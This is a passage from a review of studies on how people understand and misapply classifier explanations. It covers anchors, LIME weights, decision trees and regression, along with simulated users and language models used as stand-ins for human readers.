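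Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, found further signs that display matters, using two methods that both produce weights. They explained the outputs of a cancer-risk calculator with SHAP charts or with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, shown as charts or text. People felt they understood the Occlusion-1 explanations better and trusted them more, but the researchers concluded that format was often more important than content. If display can change how people rate two sets of weights, it could also account for some of the differences in ratings between rules and weights. Neither Delaunay nor Rago's team tested whether display changes how well people predict a model.

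### How the task affects the ranking

Rules did best in tasks where participants only had to follow the explanation. Delaunay's participants could find all the correct answers in the explanation, and Slack's could reach them by following the flowchart. Adding up weights gives readers more chances to make a mistake, with no benefit if the rule already leads to the right answer.

Weights are more useful when a rule doesn't determine the answer, either because the rule doesn't cover the record or because the reader has to choose an edit. This fits LIME's higher coverage in 2018 and the success of weights on wine edits in 2026.

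These experiments also used different data, models and participants, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the task. The 2026 experiment gives more direct evidence because the same people used the same explanations for two tasks. On the wine data, people predicted similarly well with either form when they could see the explanation, but they did clearly better with weights in the editing task, partly because the tree's thresholds didn't match the classifier's.

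## Misapplied explanations and misplaced confidence

LIME lists and anchors each describe a classifier's behavior on only some inputs, and people can mispredict the classifier by applying them to others. They may apply a LIME weight to an input where the feature has a different effect. They may also apply an anchor to a record that meets only some of its conditions, or assume that the output must change when the conditions aren't met. Researchers have rarely measured these errors directly, so most of the evidence comes from single test items and from studies of other kinds of explanation.

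### A weight that changes sign

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the first error with an LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word, trained to rate film reviews. It rates "This movie is not bad" positive, and in the LIME explanation the word "not" appears to push the rating towards positive. The network rates another review, which contains "not" and "good", negative. Someone who applied the first explanation to the second review would expect "not" to make its rating more positive, when it actually makes it more negative.

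For example, suppose the network's probability of a positive rating depends only on whether a review contains "not" and whether it contains "bad", and we fit a linear model to the four combinations, weighting each equally.

| Words in the review | Network's probability | Linear model's total |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "not" without "bad" | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "bad" without "not" | 0.10 | 0.40 |
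| Neither | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Adding "not" raises the probability by 0.80 if the review contains "bad" and lowers it by 0.40 if it doesn't. The linear model has only one weight for "not", so it uses the average of the two effects, +0.20. LIME's extra emphasis on close copies of the original review would bring the weight closer to +0.80. In either case, a reader who sees a positive weight beside "not" can't tell that the effect reverses when "bad" is absent.

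Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs readers consider close enough may differ from those the program treats as close enough. "Not good" looks like a close neighbour of "not bad" because only one word differs.

The 2018 results for the first image fit this account. Students answered far more questions after seeing a LIME list than before, but were right slightly less often.

### When a rule's conditions fail

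A condition is sufficient for an output if the output always occurs when the condition holds, and necessary if the output never occurs without it. An anchor's conditions are sufficient with high probability, but they may not be necessary.

People can easily read more into a rule than this, because they often use "if" to mean "only if" as well. A parent who says "if you tidy your room, you can go out" usually also means that the child can't go out otherwise.

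To see how such a reading leads to wrong predictions, suppose a classifier labels 500 of 1,000 inputs positive, and an anchor for "positive" covers 100 inputs with a precision of 0.95. Of the covered inputs, 95 are positive, which leaves 405 positives (45%) among the other 900. The table compares five ways of using the rule.

| How the reader uses the rule | Predictions | Right | Human precision |
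|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts "positive" when it applies, otherwise abstains | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Also predicts "positive" for 100 near matches | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Predicts "positive" for 500 inputs that meet at least one condition | 500 | 275 | 55% |
| Predicts "negative" whenever the rule fails | 1,000 | 590 | 59% |
| Guesses at random whenever the rule fails | 1,000 | 545 | 54.5% |

The second and third rows rest on the assumption that inputs meeting only some of the conditions are positive as often as any other uncovered input. In real data, these partial matches may be positive more often, which would reduce the penalty.

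The fourth reader has misunderstood the rule but still does better than the fifth, who guesses. The rule covers 100 inputs, 95 of them positive, and 55% of the remaining 900 are negative. "Negative" is therefore the better guess for those 900, but the fourth reader is wrong to be as sure about them as about the 100 that the rule covers. In a test with forced answers and balanced outputs, like the 2020 forward test, this misreading would slightly raise a reader's score.

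When a model gives one output much more often than the other, the same misreading can lead to many wrong predictions. The rule about separated women from the income data has a coverage of 0.18 and a precision of 0.95. If the classifier predicts a low income for three quarters of all records, then about 71% of the records outside the rule also get that output. A reader who predicts a high income for all of them is right on only 29% of those records and 41% of records overall. Someone who ignored the rule and always predicted a low income would be right on 75%.

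Near matches are most dangerous when an anchor is long. The nine-condition anchor in the 2018 paper describes a married blue-collar worker aged 29 to 37. Ribeiro and colleagues say that almost any change to the original record changes the output, so a reader can't safely overlook any condition, for example by applying the anchor to a man of 38 who meets the other eight.

Some readers may also misunderstand "and" in a rule, since in everyday English "he invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) gave online workers a screening quiz before asking them which of two rules was more plausible. For some groups, the quiz included pairs in which one rule had conditions that could never hold together, and workers had to prefer the other rule. With these questions,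 the share who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for rules about cities, and from 13% to 44% for rules about mushrooms.

Some of those who failed may have overlooked the contradiction. But the example rule in the instructions already said that the conditions had to hold "simultaneously", so a plain "AND" in an anchor may be even less clear. A reader who takes "AND" to mean "or" fits the case in the third row of the table.

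Experience with the model may not correct these misreadings. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind the sequence. They could propose other sequences and learn whether each one fit. The rule was just that the numbers ascend, but people found it hard to discover, presumably because they mostly tried sequences that fit their own guess.

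Someone who checks an anchor only on records that meet its conditions has the same problem. Those records get the stated output whether the conditions are merely sufficient or also necessary. To tell which, she would have to look for a record that doesn't meet the conditions but still gets the same output.

Two anchors can also give opposite predictions for one input, but this should be rare if readers apply them strictly. If each covers 100 inputs with a precision of 0.95, each has five exceptions. Any input that both cover must be an exception to one of them, so they can conflict on at most ten inputs. Loose reading makes conflicts much more common. For example, a review containing "not" but neither "good" nor "bad" half-matches both of the network's anchors. For real conflicts, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

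### The "bittersweet" review

The "bittersweet" review from Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test shows how the errors differ. The edit replaced the anchor's only word with "teary", so the rule gave no prediction. The classifier's output switched from positive to negative.

A reader who treated "teary" as close enough to "bittersweet" would have wrongly predicted "positive". A reader could have reached the correct answer, "negative", for a bad reason, by assuming that "bittersweet" was necessary for a positive output. A good reason to predict "negative" was that half of all edits changed the output, and an edit that breaks an anchor is more likely to change it than an edit that leaves the anchor intact.

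The weights were more misleading here than the rule. LIME's baseline was 0.91 and its weights were all smaller than 0.04, so the two listed words that remained after the edit could not have brought the total below 0.83. A reader who added the remaining weights to the baseline would have predicted "positive" with some confidence, while a careful reader of the anchor would have known she was guessing.

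After seeing explanations, participants got this item right in 7 of 13 responses, about what they would get by guessing. That count combines all five explanation methods, so it isn't an error rate for anchors alone. No method raised its group's accuracy above its level before the explanations.

Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods will need to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones. Their decision-boundary method was a step toward this, because it shows edits that change the output. For this review, it showed a negative version that called the film "sappy" and changed two other words. Readers still had to decide whether that version was similar to the one in the test, which Hase and Bansal acknowledge was difficult.

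### Inferring what an explanation leaves out

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the UK online, of whom 79% reported little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Participants read about a model that predicts a person's risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose, insulin and body mass index (BMI). The model was a logistic regression for 101 people and a decision tree for the other 99. Both are simple enough that the researchers could produce explanations that matched the model exactly, which ruled out unfaithful explanations as a cause of mistakes.

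Everyone saw four explanations in random order, each for a different disease and patient:

- Feature importance ranked the measurements by their overall importance to the model.
- A decision surface showed how the output for one patient would change with two of the measurements.
- A counterfactual explanation gave the smallest change that would reverse the output.
- The model's structure was either the tree itself or the regression's equation and coefficients.

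For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the right answer for the other was always "cannot infer". For example, one statement about the feature-importance chart was that a higher BMI and more insulin would increase the predicted risk, but the chart showed only how important each measurement was, not the direction of its effect.

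The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The approximate figures are calculated from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues published.

| Explanation | Stated information (%) | Unstated information (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85 | About 24 |
| Feature importance | 68 | About 20 |
| Counterfactual | 53 | 39 |
| Model structure | 50 | About 27 |

Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. When a statement concerned information the explanation did not give, participants scored below 33% with three of the four explanations, so they were not just guessing. They tended to believe that the explanation answered the question. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average.

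People who understood more of the stated information were not significantly better at recognizing what was missing. The two types of explanation that people understood best also led them to infer the most information that wasn't there, but this may be a coincidence because there were only four types.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On stated information, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong, for all four explanations. On unstated information, those who were wrong were significantly more confident with feature importance and model structure, and there was no significant difference with the other two explanations.

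The answer format may account for some of this reversal. Participants may pick "cannot infer" because they are unsure, and will then be right with low confidence. Xuan and colleagues found that their least confident participants chose this answer only slightly more often than average, 1.95 times against 1.88. This suggests a small effect across participants, but doesn't rule out that individuals chose "cannot infer" on the items they were least sure about.

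Participants may also have answered from general knowledge. Many people know that a high BMI is a risk factor for diabetes, so participants may have called the statement about BMI true even if they didn't think the chart showed it.

The experiment did not include anchors or LIME. Its feature-importance chart described the whole model and did not show whether each feature raised or lowered the output, whereas a LIME list describes one output and shows direction. The results therefore show that people readily fill gaps in an easy-to-read explanation, but not how often they misapply a local weight. An experiment by Chromik and colleagues, which Xuan's team cites, is more relevant to that question because its participants drew conclusions about a whole model from feature contributions to single outputs.

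The counterfactual questions come closest to testing how people handle cases where only some of a rule's conditions are met. In one explanation, the smallest change that would have moved a patient to low risk was a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. It was followed by the false statement that changing BMI alone would have been enough. Across the true and false versions of these questions, only 53% of answers were correct. If people often fail to see that a counterfactual requires both changes, they may also fail to see that an anchor requires all of its conditions.

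### Numbers that make a rule convincing

Explanation programs can report a rule's precision and coverage, but readers may pay attention to only one of them. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this with 32 pairs of rules about film ratings. People who saw figures for each rule made 160 judgments about which rule was more plausible, and people who didn't see the figures made another 160.

In one pair of rules, 995 films matched the first rule's conditions, and 518 of them (52%) had the rating it predicted. For the second rule, 29 of 55 films (53%) did. This percentage is called the rule's confidence. It is like rule precision, but it is measured against the films' actual ratings instead of a classifier's outputs. A rule's support is the number of films it predicts correctly, which tends to grow with coverage.

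When people saw the figures, they tended to prefer the rule with higher confidence (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.24; p < .001). They showed no such tendency for support (τ = −0.08, p = .361). Without the figures, preferences followed neither confidence nor support, which suggests that seeing the percentage led people to prefer higher-confidence rules.

The p-value for support implies a margin of error of about 0.17, so people may have given support a little weight, though probably much less than they gave confidence. Rules with more conditions tend to have higher confidence and lower support. If that was true of these pairs, people who chose the rule with higher confidence would often have chosen the one with lower support, which could hide a small preference for rules with higher support.

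When rules are learned from a fixed set of films, people who ignore support trust small samples too much. The 53% is based on only 55 films, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 40% to 66%. The 52% is based on 995 films and is accurate to about 3 points.

An anchor's low coverage limits how much the rule reveals about the model, but it doesn't make the estimate of the rule's precision less reliable, because the program can generate as many altered inputs as it needs. A reader who remembers that a rule is 97% precise but forgets that it applies to 1.5% of records will overestimate how much of the model's behavior she can predict.

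Longer rules may add to this false confidence. In a separate experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues found that people preferred longer rules about cities (τ = 0.20) and mushrooms (τ = 0.37), though not about traffic accidents or films. Among people who had passed the quiz on "and", the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). The researchers had chosen pairs of rules that covered similar numbers of cases, but a longer anchor usually covers fewer inputs, so the anchors people find most convincing could be the ones they can use least often.

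These experiments measured which rules people found acceptable and did not require them to predict anything. A person could find a rule convincing and still apply it correctly.

### How often people misapply anchors

The best evidence that people can use anchors properly comes from the 2018 study, where students mostly abstained and were nearly always right when they did answer. The number of answers also limits how many students could have read the rules as necessary conditions, since a student who did so would have had a prediction for every record. With one anchor on the rearrest data, 13 students gave only about 32 answers to 130 items, so at most three of them could have answered all ten of their items. Even three is unlikely, because only about one of the 32 answers was wrong.

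But these students had studied machine learning and were told to select the "I don't know" option unless they were very confident. People without that training or option may behave differently. The study's published figures also don't rule out near-match errors.

The 2020 test forced participants to answer, so a misreading looked the same as a guess. Neither study measured how often people apply an anchor outside its conditions or how sure they are when they do.

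Researchers could fill this gap with the question format that Xuan and colleagues used. They could show people an anchor and a record that fails one of its conditions, and ask whether the output will be the same, different or impossible to infer. Adding confidence ratings and varying how many conditions the record fails would show which mistakes people make and how confident they are in their wrong answers. A similar test with LIME could vary how far the record is from the one explained.

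### Warnings, counts and paired explanations

The simplest remedy is to tell readers what an explanation doesn't cover. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) doubts that this is enough, because an explanation leaves out too much to list and a warning helps only if readers can understand it and act on it. The first objection is weaker for anchors, where one sentence could address the main misunderstanding: "If any condition fails, the output may be either one." We don't yet know whether people would heed it.

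To make people pay more attention to sample size, Kliegr and colleagues recommend replacing percentages with counts, such as "80 out of 100". Psychologists have found that people make fewer errors of judgment with counts. However, participants in Fürnkranz and colleagues' film experiment saw both counts and percentages, and their preferences still didn't follow support. Removing the percentage might help, but the experiment had no group that saw only counts.

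In their 2025 paper, Xuan and colleagues propose complementary explanations, which are pairs chosen so that each corrects a likely misreading of the other. The second explanation should add something new, offer a broader or more detailed view where useful, avoid repetition, and share enough context with the first for readers to connect the two. The researchers express the gain from adding explanation Y to explanation X as

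IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share. The best pair has some overlap, because readers may struggle to connect two explanations that have nothing in common. The formula is more of a guide than a measurement, since the paper suggests only rough indicators of H, such as an explanation's length or the number of features it mentions.

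Their main example combines feature weights with a counterfactual explanation. Suppose cholesterol has the largest weight in a prediction of heart-attack risk. A patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would change the prediction. The counterfactual shows that a small reduction in blood pressure together with more exercise would change it. The weights keep the patient from concluding from the counterfactual that blood pressure and exercise matter most.

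Xuan and colleagues consider decision rules and counterfactuals largely redundant as a pair, since both describe feature values that determine the output. This is doubtful for anchors, because an anchor describes changes that leave the output the same, while a counterfactual describes a change that reverses it. Showing both could still mislead readers, who may become more convinced that the rule's conditions are necessary when they see one output if the rule holds and the opposite output if it fails.

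A better example to show with an anchor would be a record that doesn't meet the rule's conditions but gets the same output. A second anchor for that output would also work, if it covers records the first doesn't. Either would show directly that the first rule's conditions aren't necessary for the output.

Xuan and colleagues leave user studies of their proposal to future work. The closest existing test is the 2020 test of the composite method, whose combined display did not clearly improve accuracy. That display showed participants four explanations at once, so the result provides little evidence about a pair of explanations chosen to correct one specific misreading.

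## Simulated users

When people predict a classifier's outputs poorly, the explanation may lack the information they need, or they may fail to extract it. A simulated user, which is a program that applies the explanation by a known procedure, can help separate these causes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues knew what score a person would get by using an explanation perfectly, because their choice of records fixed it. For most explanations nobody knows this score in advance, and a simulated user is one way to estimate it.

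Chen and colleagues point out that most user studies test only a few explanation methods, often the best-known ones, because recruiting participants takes time and money. They propose screening many methods with programs, which are cheaper, and then testing the promising ones with people.

### Users that follow a fixed procedure

The Anchors paper also reports simulations. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 decision trees and a small neural network on each of three data sets (the income and rearrest data, and a third of loans). They generated explanations for one group of records, applied each explanation to every record in a separate test set, and measured precision and coverage.

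With an anchor, the simulated user predicts the stated output if all the conditions hold and otherwise abstains. For LIME, the researchers simulated two kinds of user. A naive user adds up the weights and makes a prediction for every record, however different it is from the explained one. A tuned user predicts only when the total gives one output a high enough probability.

| Data and classifier | Anchor precision (%) | Naive LIME precision (%) | Anchor coverage (%) | Tuned LIME coverage (%) |
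|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
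| Loans, trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Anchors have much higher precision than naive LIME throughout, but the naive user answers every item, while the anchor user leaves 71% to 99% of them blank. If the anchor user filled the blanks with random guesses, its accuracy would be between about 50% and 64%, below even the naive user's worst result of 65.7%. Guessing the opposite output whenever the rule doesn't apply would raise its accuracy to as much as 78% if the classifier gives each output half the time. LIME would still lead in all nine comparisons, though by only about 2 points in two of them. Forcing answers therefore reverses the ranking even without any human weakness, because one anchor covers so few records.

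The tuned user shows how well LIME could work if readers knew when to abstain. Ribeiro and colleagues set this user's threshold separately for each data set and classifier so that its precision on the test records equalled that of anchors. LIME then covers more records in five comparisons and anchors in four, so neither form has a clear lead. The researchers say this user has an unfair advantage, because nobody could set the threshold without already knowing the classifier's outputs on the test records. The threshold ranged from 67% to 91% and often varied widely between classifiers on the same data, so a reader couldn't learn one value and reuse it. The researchers also tried abstaining on records too far from the explained one, which worked worse.

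The students did not behave like either simulated LIME user. With one list on the income data, they left about a tenth of the items blank, yet their precision was 68.3%, well below the naive user's 80% or so. With two lists, their precision was 89.9%. People can therefore do worse with LIME than the naive user, and we can't tell from the simulation how close real readers come to the tuned user.

### Choosing explanations that work together

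A single anchor covers little, so Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users who see several. Their program repeatedly picks the anchor that covers the most records not yet covered. This avoids showing users near-duplicates. It also makes conflicts less likely, since the chosen anchors overlap less.

For the trees that predict rearrest, one randomly chosen anchor covers 4.8% of test records on average, while ten chosen together cover about half. Most of that increase comes from having ten anchors, since ten of average size that overlapped only by chance would cover 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or about 39%. Randomly chosen anchors probably overlap more than that, so careful selection likely adds more than the remaining 11 points.

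The researchers selected LIME explanations in a similar way. At the same precision, neither form clearly covered more records when explanations were chosen at random, but anchors covered more when the program selected the explanations. An experiment that shows people arbitrary anchors therefore puts anchors at a disadvantage. However, the simulation assumes that a reader can keep ten rules in mind and check each one without mistakes.

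### Agents that learn to use explanations

Chen and colleagues trained a neural network, which they call an agent, to predict the classifier's output from a record and its explanation. This meant they did not have to write a procedure for each explanation form. The agent learned from records with their explanations and the classifier's outputs, and was then tested on 250 new records. If it does better with one explanation form than another, that form presumably contains more usable information.

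The table gives the agents' accuracy on the income data for different numbers of training records, averaged over three random divisions of the data.

| Information given to the agent | 16 records (%) | 32 records (%) | 100 records (%) | 1,000 records (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME weights and totals | 94.2 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LIME weights only | 86.3 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| Anchors | 89.2 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
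| No explanation | 82.3 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

With 16 training records, the agents were most accurate with LIME, less accurate with anchors and least accurate with no explanation, the same order as for people in the 2020 test. Chen and colleagues present this as agreement on forward simulation, although the human figures also include the counterfactual test.

The agents also had an easier task than Hase and Bansal's participants in the forward test, because they received an explanation of the same record whose output they had to predict. For LIME, the explanation included the linear model's total, which nearly reveals the output. For anchors, the encoding that Chen and colleagues describe has room only for the rule's conditions, so the agent apparently didn't get the THEN part.

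Without the total, LIME falls behind anchors at 16, 32 and 100 training records and leads only at 1,000. At 16 records the gap is 2.9 points, with standard errors of 5.5 points for LIME and 2.0 for anchors, so either form could be ahead. The agents' ranking therefore depends on the total, which is one line of the LIME display. The result still has some use because participants in the 2020 test also saw that line, though for other records.

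Agreement on the order of three conditions would be weak evidence even if the tasks had matched. A random ordering would be right one time in six, and most useful methods would rank "no explanation" last. The 2020 data also leave it uncertain whether LIME really helped people more than anchors did.

Chen and colleagues' own experiment is a better test of the approach, though it compares only types of weights. Eighty people saw the height, length and price of pieces of furniture and judged whether a greater length would raise a model's predicted price. Each person had 15 practice items with feedback and 15 test items. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw weights from LIME, SHAP or a GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

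With 16 training items, agents scored 94.5% with LIME and between 52% and 56% in the other three conditions. People scored 69.4% with LIME and between 41% and 49% otherwise. The simulation correctly identified LIME as the only explanation that helped people. LIME's weight shows whether the price rises or falls as length increases near that item. A positive SHAP score means the item's current length contributes to a high price, which doesn't imply that more length would raise it further.

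The 25-point gap between agents and people shows that people left much of LIME's information unused. Pilot tests suggest why. Participants struggled with three or more features, so the researchers used two. When the instructions explained positive and negative scores in more detail, several participants took the explanation as a strategy and applied it instead of learning from the feedback, a mistake an agent can't make because it receives only numbers.

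An agent's score also depends on how many training examples it gets. When Chen and colleagues replaced the neural network with a program that learns decision trees, accuracy with LIME was 48% after 16 examples, no better than guessing, and 99.6% after 64. The explanations contained the same information both times, so a low score may only mean that the agent needed more examples.

### A model of memory and effort

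Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM to imitate how people reason, including how they fail. It uses the seven strategies from their interviews and has three main parts: a memory, a noisy process for reaching a decision, and a controller that chooses a strategy.

The memory stores each fact separately, such as the factor for alcohol or the threshold at one point in the tree. A fact is easier to recall the more often and the more recently the simulated person has used it. Its activation is

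A = ln(Σ t^(−0.5)) − m + noise

where each t is the time since one past use and m is the number of details that don't match what the person is trying to recall. The person recalls the fact if A is above a threshold. Suppose time is in seconds and every detail matches. A factor used 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1), or about −0.2. One used only once, 100 seconds ago, has −2.3. With a threshold of −1 and no noise, the person remembers the first factor and forgets the second.

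Trees put more strain on this memory than weights do. The simulated person must recall the attribute, the threshold and where the chosen branch leads at each test, then recall the output at the end. A path with three tests therefore takes ten recalls. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole path succeeds only 60% of the time. The longest weight list has six factors, and forgetting one with a small weight may not change the answer.

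For a decision with weights, CoXAM calculates how strongly the contributions agree:

e = |Σ wx| / Σ |wx|

Here w is a factor, x is the attribute's value, and the sums include only the attributes that the simulated person considers. The sign of the total determines which output the evidence favours. Contributions of +6, +2 and −4 give a total of 4 and absolute values that add up to 12, so e = 0.33. If all three were positive, e would be 1. The evidence depends only on the proportions of the contributions, so +60, +20 and −40 also give 0.33.

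The probability of choosing the favoured output is then approximately

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ae/ν²))

where a is the effort the person puts in and ν is the noise in their thinking. If 2a/ν² is 5, a person chooses the favoured output 84% of the time when e is 0.33 and 99% of the time when e is 1. The invented wine from the earlier example is a much closer call. Its contributions and constant add up to −2.4, while their absolute values add up to 49.6. If the constant counts as a contribution, e is about 0.05 and the person chooses the right output only 56% of the time. Weak evidence also makes decisions slower.

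Judging contributions by eye works the same way, except that the simulated person uses vague impressions of the factors instead of the exact factors. At first they know only each factor's direction, and their impressions improve as they get feedback.

For a tree, the evidence is the sum of the distances between the record's values and the thresholds on its path. This choice is questionable because a large distance at one threshold can make up for a very small one at another. A real reader who misjudges a close comparison at the top of the tree takes the wrong branch, however clear the next comparison is.

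The controller weighs accuracy against time. It values a strategy at

V = P(correct) − γT

where T is the expected time and γ is the cost of a second. CoXAM allows one second for reading a number and two for each mental calculation. If γ is 0.01, a strategy that saves two seconds is worth choosing even if it is up to 2 percentage points less accurate. This is how the researchers explain CoXAM's behavior on wine when it had both forms of explanation. It mostly followed the tree, which took 9.1 seconds, although judging weights by eye was slightly more accurate and took 11.1.

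### How well CoXAM fits

Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted a recall threshold, a noise level and a time penalty to each participant's 40 predictions, then used them to simulate answers. They compared the average accuracy of simulated and human answers in 12 conditions, which varied by data set (two), form of explanation (three, including the mix) and whether the explanation was visible. The simulated averages correlated with the human ones at .91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For edits, they replaced the noise setting with one for how far a person moves past the apparent boundary. The correlation was .72 and the typical error 5.5 points.

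CoXAM is much less accurate at predicting single answers. The published fit scores imply that it gave participants' actual predictions a geometric mean probability of 58% to 62%, depending on the condition, where a coin flip would give 50%. It did better than the researchers' simpler simulated users in every condition, but sometimes only slightly. For participants given rules for the mushroom data, a program that followed the decision tree with occasional random errors reached 58% with one adjustable parameter, while CoXAM reached 60% with three.

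CoXAM did better at predicting which of the six attributes a participant would edit. It gave the actual choice a probability of 27% to 41%, compared with 17% for a random pick.

The fitted model also gives an estimate of how well each strategy works.

| Strategy with weights | Wine (%) | Mushrooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting by approximate calculation | 48.1 | 62.7 |
| Predicting by eye | 73.3 | 52.8 |
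| Editing by inverse calculation | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Editing by eye | 50.3 | 44.9 |

Repeating an earlier edit was the least accurate strategy, but it was quick. CoXAM used it for about 43% of edits in the rules condition.

These accuracies come from simulated strategies. Nobody recorded which strategy each of the 340 participants used, so the experiment can't confirm them directly. The most surprising is the 48.1% for approximate calculation on wine, when exact calculation would give 90%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute it to wine's larger numbers, which make mental arithmetic harder, and say that mushroom factors are smaller. But students in their interviews mentioned mushroom factors of 90 and −500, and CoXAM's equations for this strategy don't penalize large numbers. A likelier cause is that large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel out on many wines, as in the invented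 example, which makes e small. Leaving out attributes could then push accuracy below 50%.

The model offers a plausible reason why participants with weights did about as well from memory. Raising the recall threshold, which makes the simulated person more forgetful, reduced accuracy more for calculation and for following the tree than for judging by eye. This result partly reflects the researchers' assumptions that following the tree requires remembering more facts and that judging by eye requires only rough impressions.

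### Language models as stand-ins

A language model can read an explanation written in ordinary words, so researchers don't have to encode it as numbers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller language models would answer questions about a passage of text. They gave GPT-5-mini one question and a smaller model's answer to it, then had it predict that model's answer to another question about the same passage. They did this with and without an explanation of the first answer, for 1,204 pairs of questions.

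Some explanations named the sentence or word that had most influenced the answer, which resembles a weight list without the numbers. Others gave the smaller model's own reasoning. Naming a sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, while naming a word changed it by about 1 point at most. Step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24 points.

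Much of that last gain came from help with the questions themselves. Reasoning from one of the models, Llama, raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other two models' answers. Explanations can therefore score well partly because they help the simulator understand the passage. The language models in Poché and colleagues' tests got similar help from the task description and class names.

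Hong and Roth did not test people, and they say it is an open question how closely a language model's predictions match human understanding. They repeated part of the test with another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which also gained most from step-by-step reasoning. This makes the result less likely to be a quirk of GPT-5-mini, but two language models can share tendencies that people don't have. Their study included no if-then rules or numerical weights, so it provides no direct evidence about which of those forms people use better.

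### Matching human averages

If a simulated user reproduces human averages, its procedure is one possible account of how people answered, but other procedures may produce the same averages. For example, average accuracy is 75% if everyone answers 75% of items correctly, or if half the participants answer perfectly and the other half guess between two outputs. The first group might need a clearer display, while the people guessing in the second might need better instructions.

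The furniture experiment was closer to the second case. Participants with LIME averaged 69.4%, and their individual scores had a standard deviation of 28 points. If they had all been equally good at the task, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 12 points. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that many participants, but not all, learned to use the weights. A simulated user with a 69.4% chance of getting each item right would match the average but very few of the individual participants.

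CoXAM allows for differences between people, but its .91 correlation comes from the same participants whose answers set its parameters. The correlation therefore measures how well CoXAM can describe known results. To test whether it can predict new ones, researchers could fit it to people who worked with the wine data and then predict other people's scores on the mushroom data. They could also leave one form of explanation out of the fitting and predict how well people would do with it.

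Even a successful test of that kind would not show how people decide whether an explanation applies to an item, which matters for anchors and LIME. CoXAM's simulated users work with global explanations and answer every item, so they never make that decision. The simulated users in the Anchors paper do abstain, but Ribeiro and colleagues chose the point at which they stop using LIME. Neither simulation can predict when a real person would stop using an explanation.

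## Weaknesses the human studies share

The table shows the designs of the three main studies. Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) and Hase and Bansal (2020) each tested anchors and LIME, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues (2026) compared trees and weights.

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 students with machine-learning training | 32 undergraduates, minus 3 exclusions | 640 online recruits, minus 300 exclusions |
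| Data | Income, rearrest, questions about two images | Income, film reviews | Wine, mushrooms |
| Rules | Anchors | Anchors | Global decision tree |
| Weights | LIME | LIME | Global logistic regression |
| Baseline | Same students, earlier round, other items | Same people, earlier round, same items | None without explanations |
| Scoring | Precision, share answered, time | Accuracy, forced answers | Accuracy and successful edits, forced answers |
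| Test items per person | 10 per round on each table, 20 on each image | 16 or 32 per test, answered twice | 40 predictions and 40 edits |

The studies differ widely in design but share a few problems, some of which could create or hide a difference between rules and weights.

### Good and bad explanations of either form

An experiment compares the rules that one program produced with the weights that another produced, not rules with weights in general. Either program can produce poor explanations. If participants predict poorly from a LIME list, weights may be hard to use, or that particular list may fit the classifier badly.

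The 2018 and 2020 studies had a built-in imbalance. The anchor program enforces a minimum precision but no minimum coverage, while LIME returns the best-fitting weights it can find, however poor the fit. This difference helps anchors when the score is precision and hurts them when participants must answer every item.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of explanations while keeping their form the same, to see how much quality can matter. They showed 200 online participants curves of 200 points each. A simulated classifier put a curve in class A if it contained a certain peak and in class B if it contained a certain valley. The peak or valley was 30 points wide and could be anywhere on the curve, among random bumps of similar size.

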